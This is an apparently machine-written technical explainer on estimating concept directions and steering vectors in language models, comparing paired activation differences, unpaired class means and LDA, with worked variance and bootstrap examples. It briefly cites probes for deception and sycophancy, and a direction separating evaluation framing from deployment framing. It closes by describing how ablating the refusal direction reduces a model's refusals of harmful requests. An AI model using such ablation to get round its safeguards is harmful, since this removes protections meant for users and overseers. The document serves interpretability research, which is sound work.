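# How paired activation differences cancel shared context, and when other estimators find the same direction

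## Matched pairs, class means and the directions computed from them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token at every layer. The vector for one prompt at one layer and token position is called an *activation*, written h. Interpretability researchers search activations for traces of human concepts. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), h has 4,096 entries.

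A *concept direction* is a direction in that space along which activations move when a concept such as truth or sentiment changes. Researchers use these directions to detect a concept or to steer the model towards it. A *probe* is a classifier that detects the concept. It is usually linear, meaning that it scores h by taking its dot product with a fixed vector. A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to h, multiplied by some factor, while the model runs, which shifts the output towards the concept. The same vector can serve both purposes, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested directions in both roles.

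*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a stock example from this field, "The city of Paris is in France." Replacing the country makes the sentence false, as in "The city of Paris is in China." The two sentences are a *matched pair*, two prompts that share a context and differ in the concept under study. We run both through the model, record the activation at each full stop, and subtract one vector from the other. Whatever the model computes about Paris, or about short sentences on geography, is in both vectors, so it cancels. The remainder is the effect of truth plus some effect of replacing one country name with another, which averaging over many cities reduces.

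The full stop is a sensible place to read activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) copied activations from one prompt into another and found that those at the end of a statement strongly influence whether the model then calls it true or false. Their *cities* dataset follows the Paris template, with one true and one false sentence for each city.

Pairs can be matched tightly or loosely. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the probed words are identical in both members ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), and only an earlier instruction differs, telling the model that it is an honest or a deceptive assistant. Their sycophancy pairs share a user's false claim that Bishkek is in Germany and differ in the reply. Their high-stakes pairs match situations but not wording. For example, one pair contrasts a request about a dam that may fail with a request about designing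 a park. Subtraction can remove only what the two members share, which is fairly little in the dam and park pair.

### A model of one pair

The following model makes "what they have in common" precise. For a pair whose positive member (true, say) has activation h⁺ and whose negative member has activation h⁻:

h⁺ = m + u + (δ + ξ)/2 + e⁺

h⁻ = m + u − (δ + ξ)/2 + e⁻

The symbols have these meanings:

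- m is the overall centre of the activations, the same for every prompt.
- u is the *context component*, the part that both members of one pair share and that changes from pair to pair: Paris or Lima, this template or that one. Its covariance across contexts is U.
- δ is the *concept shift*, the average change in activation when the concept changes and the context stays fixed. It is the quantity that most of the methods are after.
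- ξ is the *context-dependent shift*, the amount by which the concept's effect in one context departs from δ. Falsity may move the activation further for Paris, which the model knows well, than for an obscure town. Its covariance is Ξ.
- e⁺ and e⁻ are *independent noise*, variation that the two members do not share, with covariance E. The particular wrong country in the false sentence belongs here.

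The terms u, ξ and e have mean zero by construction, since any non-zero average would be included in m or δ. The factors of one half place m + u midway between the two members, without loss of generality.

The centre m is large in real networks. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy stories, then over science fiction, then over sports stories, and listed the vocabulary words closest to each average. All three lists were nearly the same and began "unthinkable, enormous, massive". "Elven" appeared in the fantasy list and "interstellar" in the science-fiction list only after the centre was subtracted.

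Now subtract the second line of the model from the first:

h⁺ − h⁻ = δ + ξ + (e⁺ − e⁻)

Taking the difference cancels both m and u, whatever their size. The two halves of the concept's effect add up to the full effect, and the noise of both members remains. We can't separate ξ from noise using a single difference. That would require several versions of the pair in the same context, for example Paris with five different wrong countries.

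### Three estimators

The *mean of paired differences* takes n matched pairs, subtracts within each and averages:

(1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The *unpaired difference of class means* takes one set of prompts that show the concept and another set, with different contexts, that do not. It averages the activations for each set, then subtracts one mean from the other. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines the calculation for any two datasets, which may differ in size. When no matched counterfactuals exist, it instead subtracts the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples with the behaviour. If those examples make up a fraction p of the whole, the result is (1 − p) times the difference between their mean and the mean of the rest, which is a shorter vector in the same direction.

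Under the model, the unpaired estimator equals

δ + (ū⁺ − ū⁻) + (ξ̄⁺ + ξ̄⁻)/2 + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

where a bar denotes an average over the prompts of one class. The centre m cancels here too. The context components do not, because the two classes have drawn different ones.

The third estimator, the *whitened classifier*, multiplies the difference of class means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which is the covariance of activations around the mean of their own class. This gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within a class. The result is the direction of linear discriminant analysis, the *LDA direction*, which goes back to Ronald Fisher's work in the 1930s. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a network that generates particle-physics events, explains that the difference of means gives the direction along which the class means lie farthest apart, while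 Fisher's criterion also favors a small spread within each class.

### History: two formulas from 2023

Most current practice comes from a few papers from 2023. An early method, activation addition, subtracted the activations of a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs instead. The two prompts in each pair share a multiple-choice question, which is u in the terms of the model, but end with different answer letters, one for the behaviour of interest and one for its opposite. The researchers averaged the within-pair differences at the answer letter, arguing that a constant prompt isolates the behaviour "while canceling out other confounding variables".

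A second line of work used a formula that doesn't require pairs. Inference-time intervention, another 2023 method, shifted activations along the line between the mean of true examples and the mean of false ones. Marks and Tegmark turned this "mass-mean" direction into a probe. They used the plain difference of class means on new kinds of data, and the whitened version on data from the same distribution as the training set. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for interpretability experiments, repeated one of their steering tests and got similar scores. A score of 1 means that steering makes the model treat false statements as confidently true as it treats true ones, or the reverse. Marks and Tegmark scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false, and the repeated test scored 0.88 and 0.98.

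Papers no longer keep the names distinct. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses "difference-in-means" for an average over matched pairs, while other papers use almost the same words for the difference between the means of two unrelated sets of prompts. Contrastive activation addition and mass-mean probing compute the same vector on matched data, though a reader could easily suppose that they differ and that the first is more careful because it subtracts within pairs.

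### The identity

The proof takes one line, because a sum of differences is a difference of sums:

(1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ⁻

The left side is the mean of the paired differences, and the right side is the difference of the class means. They are exactly equal for any dataset of any size, and the equality does not depend on the model or on any assumption about noise. The right side also does not depend on which negative activation was paired with which positive one, because changing the pairs while still using every activation once only reorders the terms in the second sum. Braun states both facts, noting that the steering vector is "insensitive to how activations are paired".

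Under the model, both class means contain m + ū, with the same ū because both classes went through the same list of contexts. The context therefore cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other, just as it cancels within each pair. Bajwa and Poesio are right that differencing on paired data "cancels whatever the pair shares", and the differencing can happen after the averaging. The benefit comes from designing the dataset so that both classes have the same contexts, and subtracting pair by pair before averaging gives the same result.

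Four pairs with two-dimensional activations illustrate this. The centre is m = (10, 10) and the concept shift is δ = (2, 4). Contexts differ only in the first coordinate. The context-dependent shift ξ is (0, 2) for Paris and Tokyo and (0, −2) for Lagos and Lima. The noise is zero for simplicity.

| City | Context u | True sentence h⁺ | False sentence h⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (−6, 0) | (5, 13) | (3, 7) | (2, 6) |
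| Tokyo | (−2, 0) | (9, 13) | (7, 7) | (2, 6) |
| Lagos | (2, 0) | (13, 11) | (11, 9) | (2, 2) |
| Lima | (6, 0) | (17, 11) | (15, 9) | (2, 2) |
| Mean | (0, 0) | (11, 12) | (9, 8) | (2, 4) |

The mean of the last column is (2, 4), which equals (11, 12) minus (9, 8). If we instead pair each true sentence with the next city's false sentence, and Lima's true sentence with Paris's false one, the differences become (−2, 6), (−2, 4), (−2, 2) and (14, 4). The first coordinate now has the wrong sign in three of the four differences and is far too large in the fourth, but the mean is still (2, 4).

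The difference of class means can be far off when the two classes come from different contexts. If the true sentences come only from Paris and Tokyo and the false ones only from Lagos and Lima, the class means are (7, 13) and (13, 9), and their difference is (−6, 4), whose first coordinate has the wrong sign. Using both members of the Paris and Tokyo pairs, which is also four sentences, gives (2, 6). This estimate misses by 2, because two cities are too few to average out ξ, while the unpaired one misses by 8.

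Readers therefore have to check a paper's data, not just its formula, to tell which estimator it used. In the *cities* dataset, every city has a true and a false sentence, so a mass-mean direction computed from the full set is a mean of paired differences, even if the code stores the sentences as two unordered groups (as the *MURANO* reproduction does). In Marks and Tegmark's Spanish–English dataset, half of the Spanish words have their correct translation and the other half have a random wrong one. No word has both, so the same code returns an unpaired difference of class means.

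The identity requires the pairs to carry equal weight, a condition that Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) include when they state it in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*. It also requires each activation to appear exactly once. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) forms its pairs after the fact by matching each positive activation to the most similar negative one, so one negative activation may serve several positives. The average difference is then the positive mean minus a weighted negative mean. In the example, if such a rule used Lima's false sentence twice and never used Paris's, the average difference would be (−1, 3.5).

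### What does depend on the partners

Like the mean, the LDA direction stays the same when the pairs are shuffled, because the within-class covariance depends on the class labels and not on the pairing. In the example it is (0.075, 3) under either pairing, much closer to vertical than (2, 4) because the contexts spread the activations widely in the first coordinate. A logistic regression on the individual activations doesn't depend on the pairing either.

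Anything that looks at the differences one at a time, before averaging, is sensitive. The table sets the original pairs against the shuffled ones.

| Statistic of the four differences | Original partners | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Mean squared distance from that mean | 4 | 50 |
| Variance in each coordinate | 0 and 5.33 | 64 and 2.67 |
| Standard error of the mean in each coordinate | 0 and 1.15 | 4 and 0.82 |
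| First principal component | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Median in each coordinate | (2, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| Mean after scaling each difference to length 1 | (0.51, 0.83) | (−0.13, 0.71) |
| Average cosine with the mean difference | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Direction of a maximum-margin classifier on the differences | (1, 1) | (−1, 8) |

**Standard errors.** The estimate is the same vector in both columns, but standard errors computed from the shuffled differences make the first coordinate look far less certain than it is. The same principle applies to before-and-after measurements on the same people. OnlineStatBook's *Difference Between Means, Correlated Pairs* describes each subject as "their own control", so differences between subjects stay out of the error. For the second coordinate, shuffling lowers the figure from 1.15 to 0.82 because each shuffled difference mixes half of one city's ξ with half of another's.

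**The difference covariance**, which is the covariance of the paired differences around their mean, also depends on how examples are paired. With the original pairs, the shared context U cancels and adds nothing to it. If members are matched with different partners, context variation from both members enters the covariance. Any method that whitens with the difference covariance therefore depends on the pairing too.

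**Squared error.** Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean of paired differences is the single vector that, when added to each negative activation, minimizes the mean squared error from its positive partner. In the example, (2, 4) is the best vector under both pairings, and only the remaining error changes, from 4 to 50. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer true partners when computing the vector, but they matter for judging how well one vector can serve every case.

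**Principal components of differences.** *Representation Engineering* (2023) scales the difference within each pair and then takes the first principal component, the direction in which the scaled differences vary most. Both steps depend on correct pairing. Even with correct pairs, the component can miss the concept, because it follows variation among the differences and ignores their mean. In the first column of the table, it is (0, 1), the direction of ξ. Im and Li point out that in the extreme case where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the mean recovers that vector and the principal component is undefined.

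Medians and per-pair scaling can limit the influence of outliers, but both can also change the result. The median difference is (2, 4) with the original partners, the same as the mean, but its first coordinate has the wrong sign when the partners are shuffled. Scaling every difference to length 1 changes the result even with the original partners, because the small differences for Lagos and Lima then count as much as the large ones for Paris and Tokyo.

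**Agreement between pairs** has been the most useful statistic in practice so far. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed contrastive-activation-addition vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the resulting vector. Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer test prompts when the differences agreed, and it often failed when they scattered. A researcher who no longer knew which examples were paired could still compute every steering vector correctly, but could not measure this agreement to predict where steering might fail.

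**Classifiers trained on differences** learn to distinguish h⁺ − h⁻ from h⁻ − h⁺. If a linear rule can separate the two kinds of difference without error, unpenalised logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin direction. In the example, shuffling changes that direction from (1, 1) to (−1, 8).

Pairing also matters when researchers split data into training and test sets. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps both members of a pair on the same side of the split, because a probe could otherwise exploit question text from the training set. Splitting by pair also preserves the identity. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80 per cent of each dataset. If sentences are sampled individually, about 32 per cent of cities have only one of their two sentences in the training set, so the classes no longer share exactly the same contexts. The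 imbalance is small with hundreds of cities, but a mean difference computed after such a split is partly unpaired.

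## How shared contexts reduce the variance of the estimate

A researcher who wants 50 true statements and 50 false ones can write both versions for the same 50 cities or use 100 different cities. If both classes draw their cities from the same population, each design gives the concept shift δ when averaged over many repetitions. (If the cities differ systematically between the classes, the unpaired difference is also biased, and adding prompts does not remove the bias.) The designs differ in how far a single estimate tends to be from δ.

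Fifty pairs is a realistic number. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. For each concept, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad".

### One coordinate

Take a single coordinate of the activation, so that h⁺ and h⁻ are plain numbers. Suppose that both have variance σ² and that the two members of a pair have correlation ρ. For unrelated prompts, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances, and averaging over n prompts per class divides it by n:

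unpaired variance = 2σ²/n

For partners, the covariance ρσ² comes off twice:

paired variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

The unpaired variance is therefore 1/(1 − ρ) times the paired variance. This factor is 2 when the correlation ρ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If ρ is negative, the factor is below 1 and pairing increases the variance.

The paired t-test uses the same arithmetic. It divides the average within-pair difference by a standard error computed from the spread of those differences. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives an example with eight pairs of classrooms, where one classroom in each pair watched a children's television programme. The average difference was 13.4, with a standard error of 4.6.

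Researchers can also pair scores when they compare language models, because two models can answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired score difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. If the two models have equal variances, this means 2(1 − ρ) = 1, so the correlation ρ between their scores is about 0.5 and pairing halves the variance of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example with the same correlation but gives a reduction of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9. That looks like a slip, since the paper's formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, also a reduction of one half.

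Matched prompts can be much more alike than two models' scores. The true and false sentences about Paris differ in one word, so the correlation between their activations may be close to 1 in many directions. Pairing could then reduce the variance by far more than half.

### All coordinates at once

With thousands of coordinates, a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance. Let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be the covariances of the positive and negative activations, and let C be the covariance between partners, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of coordinate i of h⁺ with coordinate j of h⁻. For n independent pairs, the mean of paired differences has covariance

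(Σ₊ + Σ₋ − C − Cᵀ)/n

This assumes only finite variances. In the unpaired design with fresh contexts, all prompts are independent, so the C term is zero, leaving (Σ₊ + Σ₋)/n.

The model of a pair fills in the matrices. A positive activation varies through u, ξ/2 and e⁺, and a negative one through u, −ξ/2 and e⁻. If u and ξ are uncorrelated, each class has covariance

Σ₊ = Σ₋ = U + Ξ/4 + E

Partners have the same u, and they have ξ/2 with opposite signs, so

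C = U − Ξ/4

Inserting both gives

paired: (Ξ + 2E)/n

unpaired: (2U + Ξ/2 + 2E)/n

If u and ξ are correlated, Σ₊ and Σ₋ differ, but their sum and C + Cᵀ stay the same, so both results still hold.

The context covariance U does not appear in the paired formula, while independent noise contributes 2E to both formulas. Surprisingly, Ξ counts twice as much in the paired design. This is because an unpaired difference, as in the shuffled city pairs, adds half the ξ of one context to half the ξ of another, and the sum of two independent halves has half the variance of one whole ξ.

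These results extend to the LDA direction. If the within-class covariance W is known exactly, the direction's covariance is W⁻¹SW⁻¹/n, where S is Ξ + 2E for paired data and 2U + Ξ/2 + 2E for unpaired data. In practice, researchers have to estimate W, which adds error.

### From variance to an angle

A concept direction is usually judged by its angle, so the next step is to turn variance into a cosine. Write the estimate as δ + ε, where ε is the sampling error. The expected squared length of ε is the trace of its covariance matrix, meaning the sum of the variances of all coordinates. If ε is perpendicular to δ, Pythagoras gives the squared length of the estimate as ‖δ‖² + ‖ε‖². Replacing ‖ε‖² with its expected value gives

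cosine between estimate and δ ≈ ‖δ‖ / √(‖δ‖² + trace/n)

Here "trace" is the trace of Ξ + 2E for the paired design and of 2U + Ξ/2 + 2E for the unpaired one.

Suppose that δ has a squared length of 4, and that the traces are 100 for U, 4 for Ξ and 2 for E. Context then accounts for most of the variation in activations, and a context-dependent shift is typically about as long as δ. With n = 50:

| | Paired | Unpaired |
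|---|---|---|
| Trace for one difference | 4 + 4 = 8 | 200 + 2 + 4 = 206 |
| Trace divided by 50 | 0.16 | 4.12 |
| Cosine with δ | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Angle to δ | 11° | 45° |
| Length of the estimate (δ has length 2) | 2.04 | 2.85 |
| Prompts per class for a cosine of 0.98 | 50 | 1,288 |

The last row comes from solving 206/n = 0.16. The unpaired design needs 2,576 prompts in total to match the paired design with 100. At n = 50, the unpaired vector is also about 40 per cent too long, because the error adds to its length.

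The approximation requires two conditions. First, ‖ε‖² must be close to its expected value, which happens when the variance is spread over many directions and none dominates. *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* (2026) describes the underlying effect, which is that independent noise vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length. Second, the error must have only a small component along δ. *Sub-Gaussian HDLSS Principal Component Analysis* (2026) treats an idealised problem in which the noise is exactly perpendicular to the signal. In that problem, the squared sine of the angle is exactly noise² / (signal² + noise²), and the squared noise length concentrates around the trace.

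Real activations often have a few directions with very large variance, so it is worth seeing what happens when the conditions fail. Keep the trace of U at 100, keep n at 50, and let the errors be normally distributed:

- If U is spread evenly over 100 directions, with δ among them, the unpaired cosine stays near 0.70, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.
- If all of U lies in one direction perpendicular to δ, the median cosine is about 0.82, but one sample in ten gives less than 0.52.
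- If all of U lies along δ, the estimate is nearly parallel to δ in most samples and points backwards in about 16 per cent of them.

The formula gives a fair idea of the typical error, but when a few directions dominate, the error in a single sample can be much smaller or much larger.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines a signal-to-noise ratio for steering data, R = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋), where μ is the mean difference. With δ in place of μ, the squared unpaired cosine is nR / (1 + nR). In the example, R is 4/206, or about 0.02. R is the wrong measure of precision for matched pairs because its noise term includes context variation, which the subtraction removes. The mean of paired differences can therefore be very accurate even when R is low.

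### When pairing raises the variance

The unpaired covariance minus the paired covariance is (2U − Ξ/2)/n, so pairing reduces the variance in directions where 4U is larger than Ξ and increases it where 4U is smaller. Where pairing increases the variance, U − Ξ/4 is negative, so partners tend to fall on opposite sides of their class means.

In the four-city example, Ξ exceeds 4U in the second coordinate, so shuffling the partners lowered the computed standard error there by a factor of √2.

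Multiple-choice pairs give a more practical case. In a question that Braun uses to study short-sighted preferences, the positive prompt ends with the answer "B" (10 dollars now) and the negative one with "A" (100 dollars after a week). Suppose a coin flip decides which letter goes with the behaviour in each question. Every pair then contains one A and one B, so the two activations in a pair have a correlation of −1 in the direction that separates the letters. The paired variance in that direction is 4σ²/n, twice the unpaired variance. This is easy to avoid by having exactly half of the positive prompts end in A, so that the letter effects cancel in the average.

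Under the model, pairing can at most double the variance, because Ξ + 2E is never more than twice 2U + Ξ/2 + 2E, while the possible reduction has no limit. In the n = 50 example, the trace of Ξ would have to exceed 400 before pairing increased the total variance. A single pair's difference would then have a cosine of only about 0.1 with δ, and one might doubt that a single direction was worth estimating.

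Pairing can do worse because, with the same number of prompts, n pairs sample n contexts while the unpaired design samples 2n. If there are just n contexts in total, the unpaired design can put only n/2 of them in each class. Its covariance is then (4U + Ξ + 4E)/n, which is never smaller than the paired (Ξ + 2E)/n. Pairing can therefore hurt only when model runs are limited and new contexts are freely available.

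Extra prompts can supply more versions of each pair or more contexts. With k independent versions of each member in every context, the covariance is (Ξ + 2E/k)/n. In the example, four versions for each of the 50 contexts would lower the trace from 0.16 to 0.10. Using the same 400 prompts for 200 pairs, each in its own context, would lower it to 0.04, because more contexts average out both ξ and the noise. If good contexts are hard to find, extra versions still reduce the variance.

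### Pairs as blocks

In the design of experiments, pairing is a form of *blocking*, in which the experimenter groups similar units and compares treatments within each group. The idea goes back to Ronald Fisher. The usual advice, attributed to the statistician George Box, is "Block what you can and randomize what you cannot."

Statisticians have disagreed about whether blocking can ever reduce precision. Pashley and Miratrix (2020), in *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about sampling. If the experimenter samples a set number of units from each of several large groups, such as age bands, and treats the same proportion in every group, blocking can't raise the variance. But blocking can raise it if the experimenter samples whole small blocks, such as pairs of twins. Matched prompts are like twins in this respect, because sampling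 a context brings in both of its prompts.

Pashley and Miratrix also discuss a 2008 result by Kosuke Imai, who compared randomly sampled pairs with units sampled one by one. Which design is more efficient depends on whether matching makes the correlation within pairs positive or negative. In the model of activations, this correlation has the same sign as U − Ξ/4.

Pairing can also reduce the variance in some directions of a dataset and increase it in others. *Unifying Design-based Inference* (2021) compares paired with complete randomisation for four units by computing the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the two designs. One eigenvector, with eigenvalue 2.67, describes outcomes that are alike within pairs, where pairing is much more precise. Two others, with eigenvalue −1.33, describe outcomes where complete randomisation is better. For activations, the matrix to examine is 4U − Ξ. A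 dataset of multiple-choice pairs could have large positive eigenvalues for topic and wording and a negative one for the answer letter.

Pashley and Miratrix conclude that the downside of blocking "is usually small" and that the gain can be large. Blocking seems sound for prompts too, as long as the researcher balances anything that must differ within a pair, such as the letter.

### Error bars that respect the pairs

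Researchers often measure sampling error with a *bootstrap*. They draw new datasets at random, with replacement, from the data they have, recompute the estimate each time and look at the spread. They should draw the units that they originally sampled independently, which for matched data are the pairs.

A bootstrap that resamples the two lists of activations separately breaks up the pairs and restores the variance that pairing removed. This mistake is easy to make in code because the mean of paired differences can be computed from the two lists without tracking the pairs. In the n = 50 example, the trace of the reported covariance would be about 4.12 instead of 0.16, and a direction that is typically 11° off would get error bars suited to one that is 45° off.

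In an example from Wang, two training runs from the same checkpoint looked different on a coding benchmark of 500 problems, but an unpaired bootstrap could not distinguish them. A paired bootstrap of the same scores gave a z-score of 1.7, meaning the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging each problem's score over five consecutive checkpoints reduced the noise in the models' answers and raised the z-score to 3.5.

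Error bars that ignore the pairs are cautious only when partners are positively correlated. Pashley and Miratrix show that analysing a blocked experiment as if it had no blocks can understate the variance, as happened in the second coordinate of the city example.

In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) changed the height of a bar in a chart, then copied activations from the original chart into the model's run on the altered one. A score of 1 means that the copied activations fully restored the model's original preference. In one setting with Qwen2.5-VL, copying activations for the region where the height had changed gave a mean score of 0.783 over 500 queries, and copying those for the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.328. Each query went through both conditions, so the researchers took the difference for each query and resampled at that level. The mean difference was 0.455,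 with a 95 per cent interval of 0.430 to 0.478.

**Pairs that share a topic.** Sometimes even the pairs are not independent. Suppose that the 50 pairs in the running example come from ten topics, five pairs each. Whatever a topic adds to u still cancels. But a topic can also affect ξ, for example if the model represents truth a little differently in geography than in medicine. Let half of the trace of Ξ vary by topic and half by individual pair. The trace of the estimate's covariance is then

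2/10 + (2 + 4)/50 = 0.32

This is twice the 0.16 that a bootstrap over pairs would give. Resampling whole topics, each with all five of its pairs, gives the right answer on average, but with only ten topics the interval itself is uncertain.

In real data, the correction for shared context ranges from minor to large. Miller computed standard errors for reading tests with several questions per passage. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 with the correction for shared passages and 0.44 without it, a ratio of about 3. On RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) reports intervals about 1.5 times as wide when it resamples groups of conversations rather than single conversations.

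*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) used 1,200 pairs of research proposals in 200 groups of six. The pairs in each group share the same background literature and the same four proposals. Resampling groups gave intervals 11 to 27 per cent wider than resampling pairs. For a plain average, this would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.12 between pairs in the same group. Even a weak correlation can therefore widen the intervals noticeably, and the effect grows with group size.

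Resampling should also account for related templates and paraphrases. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how models respond to safety facts, first resampled matched pairs, then repeated the analysis with 43 template families as the units. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

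Using the same item in many pairs causes a subtler problem. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compares mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, two at a time. A set of 101 structures gives 5,050 pairs, but an unusual vector for "ring" affects 100 of them. Gangloff therefore resamples structures rather than pairs. The same problem would arise with matched prompts if one false statement were paired with several true ones.

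### How many pairs steering vectors need

Braun measured how quickly the mean of paired differences converges as pairs are added, using the same 36 behaviour datasets and Llama 2 model as in the work on agreement between pairs. Activations were read at layer 13, at the answer, which was either a letter or "Yes" or "No". For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs in steps of 15, with 25 draws at each size, and computed the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun used 250 pairs for the other experiments.

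These cosines are somewhat higher than the cosines with δ would be, because the 500 reference pairs include the subset. The model gives a correction. Let s be the trace for one paired difference divided by ‖δ‖², which is 8/4 = 2 in the running example. The cosine between a vector from n pairs and a reference that contains them is then about

√((1 + s/500) / (1 + s/n))

A dataset that just reaches 0.95 at 150 pairs has an s of about 24. The same value predicts 0.92 at 100 pairs, which fits Braun's other figure. The cosine with δ itself is 1/√(1 + s/n), or about 0.93 at 150 pairs and 0.95 at 250. At 50 pairs it would be about 0.82, well below the 0.98 of the running example. Even after pairing removes the context, the remaining variation in such a dataset is large compared with δ.

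Researchers can estimate s from their own pairs without a reference vector. They compute the trace of the difference covariance, then estimate ‖δ‖² by subtracting trace/n from the squared length of the mean difference. This corrects for the length that sampling error adds.

The datasets differed considerably, and those in which steering worked best tended to converge fastest. This fits the model, in which a single difference has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + s) with δ, so a small s means that the differences agree. Braun also tried prompts that included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour but ended without an answer. For most datasets, ten such pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95, which implies that s is at most about 1. Adding the answer generally slowed convergence, perhaps partly because the answer letters add a large difference whose sign varies from question to question.

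Fast convergence did not make the vectors better for steering, though. None of the seven prompt types Braun compared clearly outperformed the others. A vector can converge quickly to a direction that includes an effect of the instruction's wording, because δ includes any difference that recurs in every pair.

Braun's experiment varies the number of pairs but does not test pairing itself. Every vector in it comes from complete pairs, so the results depend on Ξ and E relative to δ but not on U, which cancels within each pair. A direct test could use the same datasets, which have 1,000 questions each. It would compute one vector from the positive activations of n questions and the negative activations of n others, and another from n complete pairs, then compare both with a reference vector from questions that neither used. Even a perfect method would have a cosine below 1 with the reference,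 because, as *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes, two finite-sample estimates of the same direction generally do. If pairing saves as much data as in the running example, the unpaired vectors would need about 26 times as many prompts to match the paired ones.

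## When the two classes come from different contexts

Suppose that half the prompts in a population concern medicine and half concern cooking, and that the topic moves the first coordinate of the activation to +5 or −5. If a researcher draws 50 positive and 50 negative prompts, one class will usually get a few more medical prompts than the other. The average context components of the two classes will then typically differ by about 1 in that coordinate, or by 0.1 with 5,000 prompts per class. The variance formulas in the previous section describe this *chance imbalance*.

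*Systematic imbalance* arises when the classes come from different populations. If 60 per cent of the prompts in the positive source are medical but 40 per cent in the negative source are, the averages are +1 and −1. Collecting more prompts from the same two sources does not change this difference of 2.

### The bias formula

Write a⁺ for the average context component in the population that supplies the positive prompts, and a⁻ for the average in the population that supplies the negative ones. Let δ be the average concept shift over an equal mix of the two populations, so that the context-dependent shift ξ averages to zero over the mix. The noise averages to zero as well, which leaves

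expected unpaired difference = δ + (a⁺ − a⁻)

In the four-city example, splitting the cities between the classes made the average contexts (−4, 0) and (4, 0). The formula gives (2, 4) + (−8, 0) = (−6, 4), as before.

The formula does not depend on the number of prompts, n, so more data reduces the sampling error around δ + (a⁺ − a⁻) but leaves the gap unchanged. For example, suppose δ has length 2 and points along the second coordinate, perpendicular to the topic gap, which also has length 2. With the same traces as before, the squared sampling error is 206/n for the unpaired design and 8/n for the paired one.

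| Prompts per class | Unpaired: squared sampling error | Unpaired: cosine between two halves of the data | Unpaired: cosine with δ | Paired: cosine with δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.12 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.998 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.9998 |

The unpaired direction settles 45° away from δ. The gap between the two classes' contexts causes this, even though it is fairly small compared with a typical context component, which has length 10 in the example. Beyond about 50 prompts per class, the gap contributes more to the error than sampling does.

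The third column is the *split-half agreement*, the cosine between two directions estimated from non-overlapping halves of the data. It approaches 1 because both halves contain the same gap. An estimate with high agreement is therefore precise, but it may still be far from δ.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports an extreme case of this, using directions that separate tasks framed as evaluations from the same tasks framed as real deployments. Two directions computed with the same framing texts but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. When the framing texts differed, the cosine was 0.3749, an angle of about 68°. The extra component came from within the pairs rather than from unequal contexts, but split-half agreement also failed to reveal it.

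### What the refusal direction could carry

The best-known direction computed from unpaired prompts is probably the one for refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Removing this direction from a chat model's activations reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

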